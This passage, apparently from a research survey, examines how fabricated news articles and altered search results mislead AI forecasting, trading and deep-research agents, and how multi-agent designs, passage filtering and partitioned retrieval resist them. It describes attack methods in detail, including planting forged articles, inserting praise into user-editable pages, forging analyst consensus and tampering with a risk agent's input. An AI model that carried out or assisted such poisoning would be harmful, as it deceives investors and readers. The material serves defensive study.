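Neither pair of researchers published fabricated articles on the open web. Zhang and Stadie say that a live test would have meant planting fabricated financial news there, and Lu and Zhang added their articles to a private copy of the archive. Their exposure rates therefore don't account for whether a search service would collect the article, how soon it would do so, or how high it would rank a site with no reputation.

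The large systems were also reconstructions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues describe searching "high-quality news sources". If that excludes unknown websites, a forger would need a press-release service or an outlet that reprints press releases. Stadie helped to build the original, so the reconstruction is probably faithful in other respects. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI's real entry can search the web and X and run code. The reconstruction has only the frozen archive. Access to X could bring in more rumours, or an early denial of the false story.

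People have reason to rely on AI forecasting systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 xAI's entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

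Zhang and Stadie also used frozen archives, so no denial or retraction followed the false article. In the Vinci hoax, the company's denial and Bloomberg's corrections came within twelve minutes. Zhang and Stadie's results therefore apply better to a hoax about a company that is slow to respond, or to a system that searches in the first few minutes, than to a system that searches an hour after a hoax about a large company.

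*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) provides the closest evidence from live search. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov let open-source research agents search the real web and altered the results before the agents received them, as if someone had added a sentence to a Reddit thread or similar page. For some topics, the altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, which suggests that high exposure is possible outside a small archive. But they chose pages that the agents' searches already returned repeatedly, while a newly published article about the pump maker would first have to rank high enough to be returned. They also could not fully test the commercial research agents from OpenAI and Google, because that would have required planting false content on the live web.

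## False news that passes through research reports and teams of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, as an investment firm does. One agent reads the news, another assesses the risk, and a third decides on the trade or writes the report. The later agents often see only what the earlier ones wrote. Wang and Saxena found that some of these teams seldom traded on false news that usually changed a single agent's decision. But in every run, the false story still appeared in the notes the agents passed to one another.

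### How a claim changes between agents

Suppose a little-known website reports that the pump maker's finance chief has resigned. The article is dated Tuesday, relies on one unnamed source and says the company has not confirmed the news.

A news analyst agent condenses thirty such articles into a page for the other agents. It keeps the resignation, because that could move the share price, and leaves out the website, the date and the lack of confirmation. A risk reviewer reads only that page and raises the company's risk rating from moderate to high. The agent that writes the final report then finds the resignation in both the news summary and the risk review, and may count them as two findings, although both rest on the same article.

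The fund saves the report, which is dated Thursday. If the pump maker denied the story on Wednesday, an agent that searches the fund's files a week later will find both the denial and a newer report from the fund's own system that treats the resignation as fact. An agent that gives more weight to recent or in-house sources would rely on the report.

This sequence is an illustration. The trading experiments below count changed decisions or forecasts but do not record whether each summary kept the source, the date or the hedging. *TrustTrade* (2026), which proposes a team of trading agents, does list among its limitations that the reports its models write for later stages can omit, slant or misstate information.

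In Wang and Saxena's tests of wording, describing a claim as unconfirmed cut its success rate by 60% to 80%, so a summary that drops the hedge could restore much of the claim's effect. A summary could also weaken a claim by dropping its named source or urgent tone. Removing either one from a report of a chief executive's arrest cut the report's success rate from 100% to zero. Wang and Saxena tried each wording on only one stock, five times, and the agent read the item directly, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a chain of summaries.

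### Teams that blocked the trade

Wang and Saxena compared their single agent with three teams, each ending with a trader given the same instructions. In the linear team, a news analyst writes for a risk evaluator, which writes for the trader. In the star team, three analysts cover the company's finances, its price patterns and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their views for the trader. In the debate team, three analysts form separate views, exchange them over two rounds and hand the whole discussion to the trader.

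Each team read one false text of each of the five types on each of eight stocks, and did this five times. The table gives the share of runs in which the action changed. The last column compares each team's decision with its own normal decision instead of the single agent's.

| Design | All five types | Invented event only | All types, against own normal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 100% | 75% |
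| Linear | 28% | 12% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 100% | 84% |

The star team did no better than the linear one when the false text was an invented event. Its 9%, the number most likely to attract a builder, reflects its advantage on the other types of text, such as fake indicator panels and fake agreement among sources. The 12% is also weak evidence because it amounts to about five runs in forty, which could all come from one stock.

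According to Wang and Saxena, the aggregator and the risk evaluator check the false claim against other analysts' views and the genuine indicators, so the trader receives a cautious assessment instead of the raw story. As in the GPT-4o tests, genuine indicators can expose a fake panel but not a false report about an executive, so something else probably explains the fall from 100% to 12%.

The method of counting successes may again explain part of this. On seven of the eight stocks, the single agent normally made no trade. If the agents owned no shares here either, a team that believed the bad news and made no trade would count as having resisted it.

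In their account, debate failed because it made one false story look like a consensus among three analysts, and the trader acted on that agreement. The analysts had all read the same feed, so their agreement added no evidence. In a separate test on six stocks, the debate team's rate was already 97% with ordinary false text, so a forged claim that analysts had already reached a consensus could raise it only slightly, to 100%.

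### A falsehood that stays in the report

A trader has to choose between buying, selling and holding, and a doubtful story may not change that choice. A report writer doesn't have to make such a choice, so it can mention every development in the analysts' notes, and readers expect it to mention a finance chief's resignation. After reading the same cautious note, the trader may therefore do nothing while the writer includes the resignation, with or without the caution.

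Wang and Saxena checked whether the false story survived by searching the agents' intermediate notes for its key words. The words appeared in 100% of runs for all three teams. A note that questions the story would also contain them, so this result shows that the story passed through the team but is little evidence of whether the agents believed it. The success rates in the table measure only the trader's action.

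A firm that sends its agents' reports to clients therefore can't rely on the star team's 9%, because its system could refuse to trade on the resignation and still tell every client about it. The firm would have to test the reports separately and count how many state the invented event as fact, how many mention it with a warning and how many leave it out.

### Votes, peer review and separate channels

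Two other studies compared single agents with teams, and the single agent did worst in both. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 10% of the news with fabricated articles that favoured either buying or selling. They tested Bitcoin and four large US stocks from January to March 2026. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) used data from November 2021. They had a language model write negative social-media posts about Apple and fed the posts to one analyst in a team. These posts spread a gloomy mood and did not have to report an invented event.

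Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a given day if it changed the system's decision to the one the attacker wanted. They pooled the results for fabricated news with those for two other attacks, one of which requires access to an analyst's instructions. Attacks meant to make the system buy succeeded 70% of the time against a single agent using GPT-4.1, and between 29% and 48% of the time against four team designs. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the rates were 88% for the single agent and 60% to 82% for the teams.

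The results for fabricated news alone show that the choice of team guarantees little. Each team had a market analyst, a social-media analyst and a news analyst, and only the news analyst read false articles.

| How the team decides | GPT-4.1, push to sell | GPT-4.1, push to buy | Qwen3, push to sell | Qwen3, push to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise after reading each other, then average | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
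| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent decides from all reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Majority voting was the safest design in three of the four columns and the worst in the other. With three analysts, the other two can outvote a single misled one. But GPT-4.1's analysts leaned towards buying, and on 44.6% of the days that counted, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so the misled analyst's vote created a majority. When false content reached two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

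This failure also reduced returns. Without an attack, the voting team beat a buy-and-hold investor by 12.3 percentage points. Sustained false news in favour of buying cut that lead to 0.3 points. The lead of the team with a single decision-maker fell from 5.4 points to 1.4.

False news of a resignation encourages selling, so the sell columns matter more for the pump maker. The GPT-4.1 figures in those columns are all below 6%, and repeat runs varied by about 4.5 points, so they barely distinguish the designs. With Qwen3, the chain and the team with mutual revision were misled much more often. A firm that tested its team on one model and later switched to another could lose most of its protection without changing the design.

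The experiments disagree most about agents that read each other's work. Wang and Saxena's debate team was as vulnerable as a single agent. In Na and colleagues' tests, mutual revision was the safest design against false buying news with GPT-4.1 and the worst with Qwen3. Whether an agent corrects or repeats a colleague's mistaken report seems to depend on the model. Na and colleagues' design with one decision-maker is the closest to Wang and Saxena's star team. Its rates ranged from 5.6% to 66.7%, so Wang and Saxena's 9% seems specific to one small model and one set of stocks.

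The attacker's success rate rose much more slowly than the share of false articles. In a fuller version of the system, with researchers, a trader and a risk manager, false news in favour of buying succeeded 19.1% of the time when it made up 10% of the items, about 28% when it made up 40%, and 30.6% when it made up 80%. An insider who tampered with the risk manager's input succeeded on more than 95% of days, because that agent made the final decision and nothing checked it afterwards.

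Sua and colleagues measured forecasts as well as trades. For a single stock, their belief shift is the average difference between the forecasts with and without the attack over $T$ days:

$$\text{belief shift}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t^{\text{attack}}-f_t^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The first two columns of figures show how much the final forecast shifted with two small models, and the last shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points. A negative shift means that the forecast became more pessimistic. Each range in the table covers tests in which false posts made up 15% to 75% of those the analyst read.

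| Design | Shift, GPT-4o-mini | Shift, Qwen2.5-7B | Return, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −1.46 to −1.90 | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| Analysts and one coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.55 to −0.87 | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that talk to each other | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.63 to −0.94 | −0.3 to −2.4 |
| One optimist and one pessimist, then a merger | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.29 to −0.41 | −0.1 to −1.3 |
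| Three coordinators on overlapping pairs, then a merger | −0.31 to −0.41 | −0.25 to −0.34 | +0.1 to −1.1 |

Sua and colleagues recommend the last two designs. But with GPT-4o-mini, the team with an optimist and a pessimist ended up with forecasts about as gloomy as those of the team with one ordinary coordinator, although it lost less money. The forecasts are a better guide than the returns, which come from one stock in one month. Only the team with overlapping pairs clearly beat the ordinary coordinator on both models.

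Its structure suggests why. One coordinator focuses on company finances and social media, one on social media and news, and one on news and finances. The output of the coordinator that left out social media hardly changed. The merging agent also had instructions to give outliers less weight and to reward agreement. The protection therefore depends on the false story staying in one channel. A forged press release about the pump maker that also spread on social media would reach all three coordinators.

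In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that chooses its own tools as it goes with a system that always follows the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. They fed both coordinated fake news about invented crises and breakthroughs, while share prices stayed genuine. The agent that chose its own tools gained 11.59% in a month with real news, but 5.26% with fake news. At one point it had 77% of its portfolio in a single stock. The fixed system gained 5.83% with fake news and never put more than 19% in one stock.

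Yan and colleagues call the fixed system's return close to normal, but elsewhere in the paper its return without an attack is between 0.91% and 0.99%. The fake news may therefore have changed its trading considerably and happened to make money. The low concentration is more convincing, since it was the same without an attack. They attribute the low concentration to the system's structure and point out that its decisions still followed the false stories. A limit on position size is useful because it works even when every agent in the team treats the news as true.

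### Research reports built on public pages

Deep-research agents write reports with citations, and a false claim in such a report is itself the harm. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often text that reached such an agent also appeared in its report. They invented products, services and a restaurant, and added about 13 words praising one of them to the search result for a page that anyone can edit or comment on.

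Once an agent had received the altered result, its report mentioned the invented name 38% to 51% of the time. For Co-STORM, an open system in which several agents discuss a topic before one writes the report, the two steps combine as

$$\Pr(\text{mention})=\Pr(\text{received})\times\Pr(\text{mention}\mid\text{received})\approx 60.6\%\times 50.6\%\approx 30.7\%$$

Co-STORM cited the altered page whenever it received it, because it adds every search snippet to its shared notes. OmniThink, which keeps only the three most relevant passages for each section of a report, cited the altered pages 46% to 67% of the time. Even when the agents read whole Reddit threads and the addition made up at most 4% of the text, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the invented name.

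Reports answering questions about investing in cryptocurrency were harder to influence. They often cited the altered page but named the invented currency between 0% and 30% of the time, depending on the system. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models treat an unknown currency more cautiously than an unknown roadside-assistance company. Models might accept a false report of a resignation more readily than an invented currency, because a resignation concerns a real company and is a common kind of event, but the experiment did not include invented events.

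Commercial agents differ in how much they rely on user-generated pages. Across the same 176 questions, these pages received 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% of those in OpenAI Deep Research's. An agent can also use a page without citing it, so these shares are minimums. At least one community, a Reddit forum on medical supplements, has already had to respond to real attempts at manipulation. After press coverage of an early draft, it recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation. When Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, altering one page led it to recommend an invented compound about 10% of the time.

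### A false claim on the live web

BBC reporter Thomas Germain ran the kind of live test that the researchers avoided, using a harmless claim. In February 2026, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he described how he got both companies' tools to present him as the technology journalist who can eat the most hot dogs. He told the story again in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. After a tip that one blog post could be enough, he wrote an article on his little-visited personal website, citing the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place. Chatbots were repeating the claim within a day.

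In this test, real search systems had to find and select the page, a step that the simulations skip. But it was an easy case. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so no other page contradicted him.

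## Why the agent states the invented event as fact

No other page confirmed Germain's claim, and a careful reader would have wanted a second source before repeating it. Financial agents rarely require one. Four explanations are common. The model can't check an event that happened after its training. Its task is to use evidence rather than verify it. Any doubt it expresses doesn't affect its answer. And it responds to wording that makes a story sound credible. All four could be true, but each calls for a different fix, and some are better supported than others.

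### No memory of last night's news

Researchers first studied this problem as knowledge conflict, in which a retrieved document contradicts something the model learned in training. According to Zhang and Stadie, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) found that models tend to follow the document if it is coherent. They also cite *Truth or Dare* (Su, Chu et al., 2026) for the finding that the style and amount of the evidence affect how strongly a model follows it.

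In those experiments, the model could check the document against its memory, but it usually can't do this with breaking news. The model may remember who the pump maker's finance chief was when its training ended, but that person could still have resigned last night. Zhang and Stadie confirmed that their models had no relevant knowledge to fall back on by asking each one, without search, about 20 dated events from 2026. Every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

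They then tested whether a model could recognise a fabricated article from its text alone. They used 195 sets of five passages, with one fabricated article and four genuine ones in each set. The model saw one passage at a time and had to say whether it was fabricated. It knew the date but had no search tool. The last column of the table comes from the forecasting test, in which the models read the fabricated article as evidence.

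| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Opposing stock forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 75% |

Together the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones. A flag therefore tells the owner little, even when one passage in five really is false:

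$$\Pr(\text{fabricated}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.2\times 0.98}{0.2\times 0.98+0.8\times 0.46}\approx 35\%$$

If one passage in a hundred were false, the share would be about 2%. An agent that dropped every passage it flagged would lose much of the news it is meant to read.

The same models did far better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They identified it 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The hint makes the task easier because the models only have to find the most suspicious passage. They can skip deciding how suspicious a passage must be to count as false, the step they fail at when they judge passages one at a time.

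Nobody can tell a deployed agent that exactly one of its passages is false, because nobody knows how many are. On most days there are presumably none, and a model told to find the one fabrication would then discard a genuine story. If a forger had planted three articles, the model would remove only one of them.

The 94% also may not measure an ability to recognize false news. Language models wrote all the fabricated articles, and a detector of machine-written text placed about a third of the stock articles outside the range it found for genuine news. The models may have picked up on the same signs of machine writing. Zhang and Stadie conclude that this kind of check judges style, which a forger can imitate.

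Wang and Saxena argue that there is a limit to what any detector can do if it sees only the text. Such a detector gives the same answer whenever it sees the same words. Suppose that a forger reports the finance chief's resignation today, and that next month the finance chief really resigns and a newspaper happens to use the forger's exact words. A detector that blocks the forgery will also block the true report. Real forgeries are seldom that close to a genuine article, so a detector can still catch some of them by differences in the writing, but it becomes less effective as forgers write better.

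### A task that asks for a forecast

A model that can't verify the event could make a cautious forecast as easily as a confident one. To find out how the models used the article, Zhang and Stadie had another language model read the written explanation for every attacked forecast. It judged whether the invented event was a reason for the forecast and whether the explanation included any doubt that the event was real.

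The simple system that searches once based its forecast on the invented event in 95% of cases and questioned the event in its explanation in 6%. In the two large systems, 77% of the AIA Forecaster's agents and 80% of the Grok system's runs relied on the event, and only a few percent questioned it.

The definition of doubt was broad enough to include even the word "reportedly". But the prompt allowed only two or three sentences of explanation, so a model could have left out a doubt for lack of space. Gemini 3.7 Flash audited the explanations, including some it had written itself, although one of the researchers spot-checked its labels. A model's stated reason is also not always what produced its answer, but here the reversals are separate evidence that the article mattered.

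The forecasting prompt described the evidence as possibly incomplete or unreliable and instructed the model to weigh it critically. It also required the model to always give a number, and to rely on the supplied passages and whatever else was knowable at the time. It did not require the model to identify which events a second source had confirmed, and it provided nowhere to record them. Wang and Saxena's trading agent was similarly constrained because it could not postpone its decision until the company had commented.

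Although each AIA agent could have used one of its searches to look for a second report of the event, only 4% of the agents' explanations questioned it.

The table above gives the best evidence that a model's suspicion depends on what it is asked. When asked about the passages directly, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every fabricated one and two thirds of the genuine ones. When Claude had to forecast, the fabricated article still reversed 75% of its opposing forecasts. GLM-5.3 Flash was much less suspicious but had the same reversal rate. Claude's flags could not have helped its forecasts much, though, because it also flagged most of the genuine passages.

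Lu and Zhang's small forecasters also gave too much weight to genuine news. With no attack, their average forecast was 20% when the system had found no relevant articles and 46% when it had found three to five, although only 15% of the questions ended in "yes". They were badly wrong on some questions where true stories, such as a report of a letter of apology from Zelensky to Trump, pointed to the wrong answer. In the attacked examples Lu and Zhang describe, the model's reasoning called the invented events "recent confirmed developments" and disregarded how rarely such events happen. Lu and Zhang conclude that the model treats anything on the subject as strong evidence, and that a forger can supply such evidence at will.

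More forceful instructions might help, but the one relevant test is hard to interpret. Lu and Zhang's more careful forecaster was easy to mislead even though it was instructed to distrust single-source reports. That instruction suited the attack poorly, because five fabricated articles covered the same event and the story no longer appeared to have a single source. Another instruction was to move the forecast for concrete, confirmed developments, and the fabricated event was presented as one. Because this forecaster also selected its articles more strictly, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

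### Doubt that does not change the answer

In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, only the AIA Forecaster's supervisor often commented on sourcing. In 29% of attacked runs, it wrote that the event's only source was a single wire report or that the event was missing from other coverage.

These comments rarely affected the forecast. The supervisor's own number replaces the average of the ten agents only when the supervisor reports high confidence, which happened in 10 of the 300 runs in which the researchers had placed the article in the agents' search results. A supervisor that isn't sure whether the event happened is unlikely to report high confidence. When it doesn't, the agents' average stands, and most of those agents had relied on the article.

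The supervisor was not always right, so giving it more authority alone might make matters worse. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of them it moved the forecast towards the fabricated article. Its own searches had returned the article every time. Zhang and Stadie suggest a narrower rule, untested so far, that would discount any event with a single source. Under this rule, the system would act on the supervisor's comment, but it would also discount a newspaper's genuine scoop until somebody else confirmed it.

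Single models also commented on conflicting evidence without giving less decisive answers. When the researchers supplied two fabricated articles with opposite implications, 83% of the explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction of the share price. Models that mentioned the conflict gave a decisive number just as often as models that didn't.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the advice models give. The researchers held four-step conversations with small open models on subjects that included health and finance. At each step the system retrieved five more documents, some misleading, and kept the earlier ones. At the third step the researchers asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and at the fourth they asked it what to do. The table shows how often the model acknowledged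 a contradiction at the third step and how often an automated judge rated its final advice dangerous.

| Model | Acknowledged a contradiction | Final advice rated dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |

The model that most often acknowledged contradictions also gave the most dangerous advice. Within each of these four models, acknowledging a contradiction made no significant difference to how often the model gave dangerous advice. Yu and colleagues call this the monitoring-control gap, meaning that a model can report a problem with the evidence without adjusting its recommendation.

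They also tried changing the instructions. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty cut its rate of dangerous advice by between 33% and 48%, depending on who or what judged the advice. With Llama-3-8B, every alternative instruction they tried raised the rate, including one to be sceptical. Builders can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

The percentages are not very reliable. The automated judge agreed with human raters barely more than chance and overstated danger about threefold. The program that counted acknowledgements searched for keywords, and roughly half of its matches were the word "however". Yu and colleagues present their results as a qualitative diagnosis rather than a precise measurement, and a smaller set of human ratings supports their main finding.

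Their account of the cause is weaker. They trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity during the third step, and it predicted dangerous advice at the fourth with 64.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. They take this as a sign that the model represents the danger internally but does not act on it. However, the classifier did best at the first layer, before the model has done much processing, so it may have responded only to the words in the prompt.

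### Signs of credibility

The wording of a false story also matters. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the report of a chief executive's arrest always changed the trading agent's decision, but never did once they removed its named source or its urgent tone. Changing a report's length made little difference.

Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility, since the same claim lost its effect when the wording changed. The evidence is thin, with one stock per report and five runs per wording. Even if the five runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 50%. They weren't really independent, because the model was set to vary its answers very little, so each set of five runs is closer to one observation than to five.

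Some of the edits also removed information, and an agent could reasonably react less without it. Wang and Saxena count a mention of a trading halt as a source, but the halt is a separate fact about the market. The phrase that says when the arrest happened helps a trader judge whether the share price probably reflects it already. A hedge also does not always protect the agent. Rumours of friendly takeovers were among the most effective invented events, even though the example that Wang and Saxena print is described as unconfirmed.

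Lu and Zhang's results seem to show the opposite. They labeled the same fabricated articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in their archive, and the average forecast rose by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 percentage points respectively. They conclude that a story's source does not affect the forecaster. Wang and Saxena contrast this result with their own and suggest that attribution affects a trading agent but not a forecaster.

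A simpler explanation is that the two tests changed different things. Wang and Saxena removed a source from the story's text, while Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's name. Lu and Zhang's instructions for writing the articles had asked for named officials, quotations and exact figures, so a story attributed to an obscure website still contained all of these.

The publisher's name may not have reached the forecasting step. Lu and Zhang's system condenses each article into a list of points before it forecasts, and neither the summary prompt nor the forecasting prompt they print has a separate place for the publisher. If the summaries left the name out, the three results had to be almost identical. The test would then show that the system lost the label, but not how the model would have used it. The test also covered only small open models, so we don't know whether a current commercial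 model gives the pump maker's own website more weight than an unknown one.

### What a stronger model could change

A stronger model could give less weight to dramatic wording, but the benefit would be limited. Genuine reports of an arrest also name the investigators and sound urgent, and a forger with a similar model can imitate a newspaper's style.

It might also let its doubts affect its answer, for example by moving a forecast closer to zero when two articles conflict. Size alone doesn't seem to produce this behavior. When Yu and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models, the rate of dangerous final advice rose from 55% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. They used a different judge for the largest model and ran the two largest in compressed form, so the exact size of the increase means little. These models are also old, and newer ones trained differently may behave differently. Changing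 the model can't remove the AIA Forecaster's confidence rule, though, because the rule is part of the software around the model and the builder would have to rewrite it.

The builder also controls the task, so they don't have to wait for a stronger model that might look for a second source without being told to. They can instruct the agent to list which events have independent confirmation, and use ordinary software to hold any trade that depends on an unconfirmed event. None of these studies tested that combination.

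Better reasoning helps when the prompt contains something to check the false item against, as it did when GPT-4o rejected the fake market indicators. When the false item is a report about an executive, the prompt contains nothing to check it against. A later training cut-off would not help, since a resignation from last night will always be more recent than the model's training data. A stronger model could search more skilfully for the company's own announcement, but it would still need an announcement to find and a way to tell that the company had issued it.

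## Filtering passages and splitting the archive as defences

If a model can't reliably discount false articles, a builder can try to keep them out of its input. Zhang and Stadie tested the two defences they consider strongest among those that don't require retraining the model. Passage filtering deletes suspicious text before the model makes its forecast. Partitioned retrieval gives each of several runs a different part of the archive, so that one false article reaches only one run. Both methods worked against a single false article, but they also made the forecaster respond less to genuine news.

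### Deleting suspicious passages

Companies already sell filters for retrieved text. Microsoft's Prompt Shields scans retrieved documents and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails filters retrieved passages, but these products look for planted instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie used the same mechanism to look for false news:

1. The retriever finds five passages as usual.
2. The forecasting model reads each passage on its own, knowing the date, and answers whether it is fabricated.
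3. The software deletes every passage that the model calls fabricated.
4. The same model makes its forecast from the passages that remain. In 5% of cases none remained, and it forecast from the question alone.

The filter cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23% on 100 stock questions with the fabricated article placed at the top of the context. On ForecastBench's stock questions, it cut the rate from 67% to 17%. Since 17% to 20% of opposing forecasts reverse by chance in this system, the filter removed nearly all of the article's effect. It deleted 99.7% of the fabricated articles. Articles that pointed the wrong way lowered accuracy on ForecastBench by 25 points without the filter, which eliminated any measurable loss.

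But the filter also deleted 34% of the genuine passages. As a comparison, Zhang and Stadie had put fresh genuine articles in the same top position, and the filter deleted 47% of those. If the pump maker's finance chief really resigned and only one trade paper reported it, the filter would delete the report almost half the time.

Even with no attack, 27% of decisions (up, down or too small to act on) changed when the filter was on. Rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about 9 points. The filter also led the forecaster to predict fewer moves large enough to act on. Of the forecasts that had been that large, only 37% stayed so and kept their direction. Accuracy did not fall measurably, but it was already low without the filter.

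### One false passage in a thousand

In the test, one passage in five was false, but the share in a real archive is presumably far smaller. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 is false and that the filter performs as it did in the test. It would then delete

$$999\times 0.342\approx 342\ \text{genuine passages}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times 0.997\approx 1\ \text{false one.}$$

Of the 343 passages deleted, 342 would be genuine news. For half of the deletions to be correct, the filter could wrongly delete only about one of every 1,000 genuine passages, instead of the current 342.

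Many of those deletions would do little harm, because other articles repeat the same facts. A large company's results appear in dozens of places, and some of those reports would pass the filter. The filter does the most harm when it removes news that only one outlet has, which is also the news a trader would pay most to see early.

### Splitting the archive among eight runs

Partitioned retrieval divides the passages that a search returns into separate groups, has the model answer the question once from each group, and combines the answers. It doesn't try to decide which passages are false, but a forged passage is in only one group, so it can affect only one of these answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, in a defence called RobustRAG.

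Multiple-choice answers are easy to combine because the software can count votes. Free-text answers are harder because a program would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from only the frequent keywords. Another version adds up the probabilities each group produces for each possible next word (or part of a word) and normally picks the one with the highest total.

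The attraction of this design is that it allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an attacker can add $k'$ forged passages, and each passage gets one vote. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the genuine passages that remain. If

$$v_1-v_2>k',$$

no forged text can change the winner, however well the attacker writes and however much they know about the defence. With nine genuine passages split six to three, one forged passage can only make the vote six to four. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one forged passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of short factual questions, their system was 71% accurate without an attack, and they could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions. The system may also answer many of the others correctly under attack, but without a guarantee. In actual attacks, success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%.

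A forecast is a number, so Zhang and Stadie could use the median instead of keywords. They divided the archive itself into eight parts, let each of eight runs search only its own part, and reported the median of the eight forecasts, which is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth in order. The table shows invented forecasts of the pump maker's five-day return, in which every run that reads the false resignation story forecasts a 6% fall.

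| Runs that read the false story | Eight forecasts in order, % | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −6, −6, −6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| 4 | −6, −6, −6, −6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 |
| 5 | −6, −6, −6, −6, −6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | −6.0 | −3.5 |

One misled run barely moves the median but drops the mean to about zero. The median would still be 0.8 even if that run had forecast a 60% fall. When most runs read the story, the median becomes their forecast, and with an even number of runs, half can be enough to change its direction. The median also protects less when the forecasts from the unaffected runs include both gains and losses, because a small shift can then change its sign.

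In Zhang and Stadie's most quoted result, partitioning cut the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. They compared a system in which all eight runs read the article with one in which only one run did, so the 82% applies only if an undefended system always finds the article. When the systems ran their own searches on ForecastBench, a system with a single search reversed 22% of opposing forecasts, and the partitioned system reversed 14%. On a smaller set of stock questions, eight runs sharing one archive reversed 20%, and eight runs with separate parts of it reversed 15%. Both differences could be due to chance. Partitioning helps most when the undefended system would nearly always find the article, as the large multi-agent systems do.

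With no attack, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% for a rerun of the plain eight-run system. It also reduced the response to a new genuine article by about a third. A true story reported by only one outlet also reaches few runs, and the median gives it no more weight than a false one.

### Using both defences together

Each defence has a weakness that a forger could exploit. Zhang and Stadie altered genuine articles to mislead the forecaster, and the filter deleted only 35% of them. These articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether the filter was on or off. Filtering still limits what a forger can achieve, because altered articles are a weaker attack than invented ones, which reversed 74% of opposing forecasts without a filter.

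Four invented articles about the same event raised the partitioned system's reversal rate from 15% to 38%, because they landed in several parts of the archive. The plain eight-run system's rate was 33% on the same questions, so dividing the archive no longer helped. Zhang and Stadie report that Lu and Zhang's small forecasters had the same problem once false articles formed a majority.

Filtering and splitting have different weaknesses, so Zhang and Stadie ran the filter inside each of the archive's eight parts. The table shows how often forecasts reversed when the systems did their own searching. About 9% of opposing forecasts reverse by chance in the plain eight-run system.

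| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented | 38% | 11% |
| 4 altered | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered | 18% | 14% |
| 16 altered | 26% | 18% |

With up to four articles of either kind, the combined defences kept reversal near the 9% chance rate. They protected less well against sixteen altered articles, because at least one still reached the model after filtering in 38% of runs. Reversal was then 18%, which is 11 points higher than with four articles (95% interval 2 to 20). That rate is based on 42 questions and is not statistically distinguishable from chance. The share of decisions that changed, 17% with sixteen articles and 9% with none, is clearer evidence that the protection weakened.

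Zhang and Stadie tested the combination against at most four invented articles. A forger could easily post more, since the soda-ash investor posted seventeen in three days.

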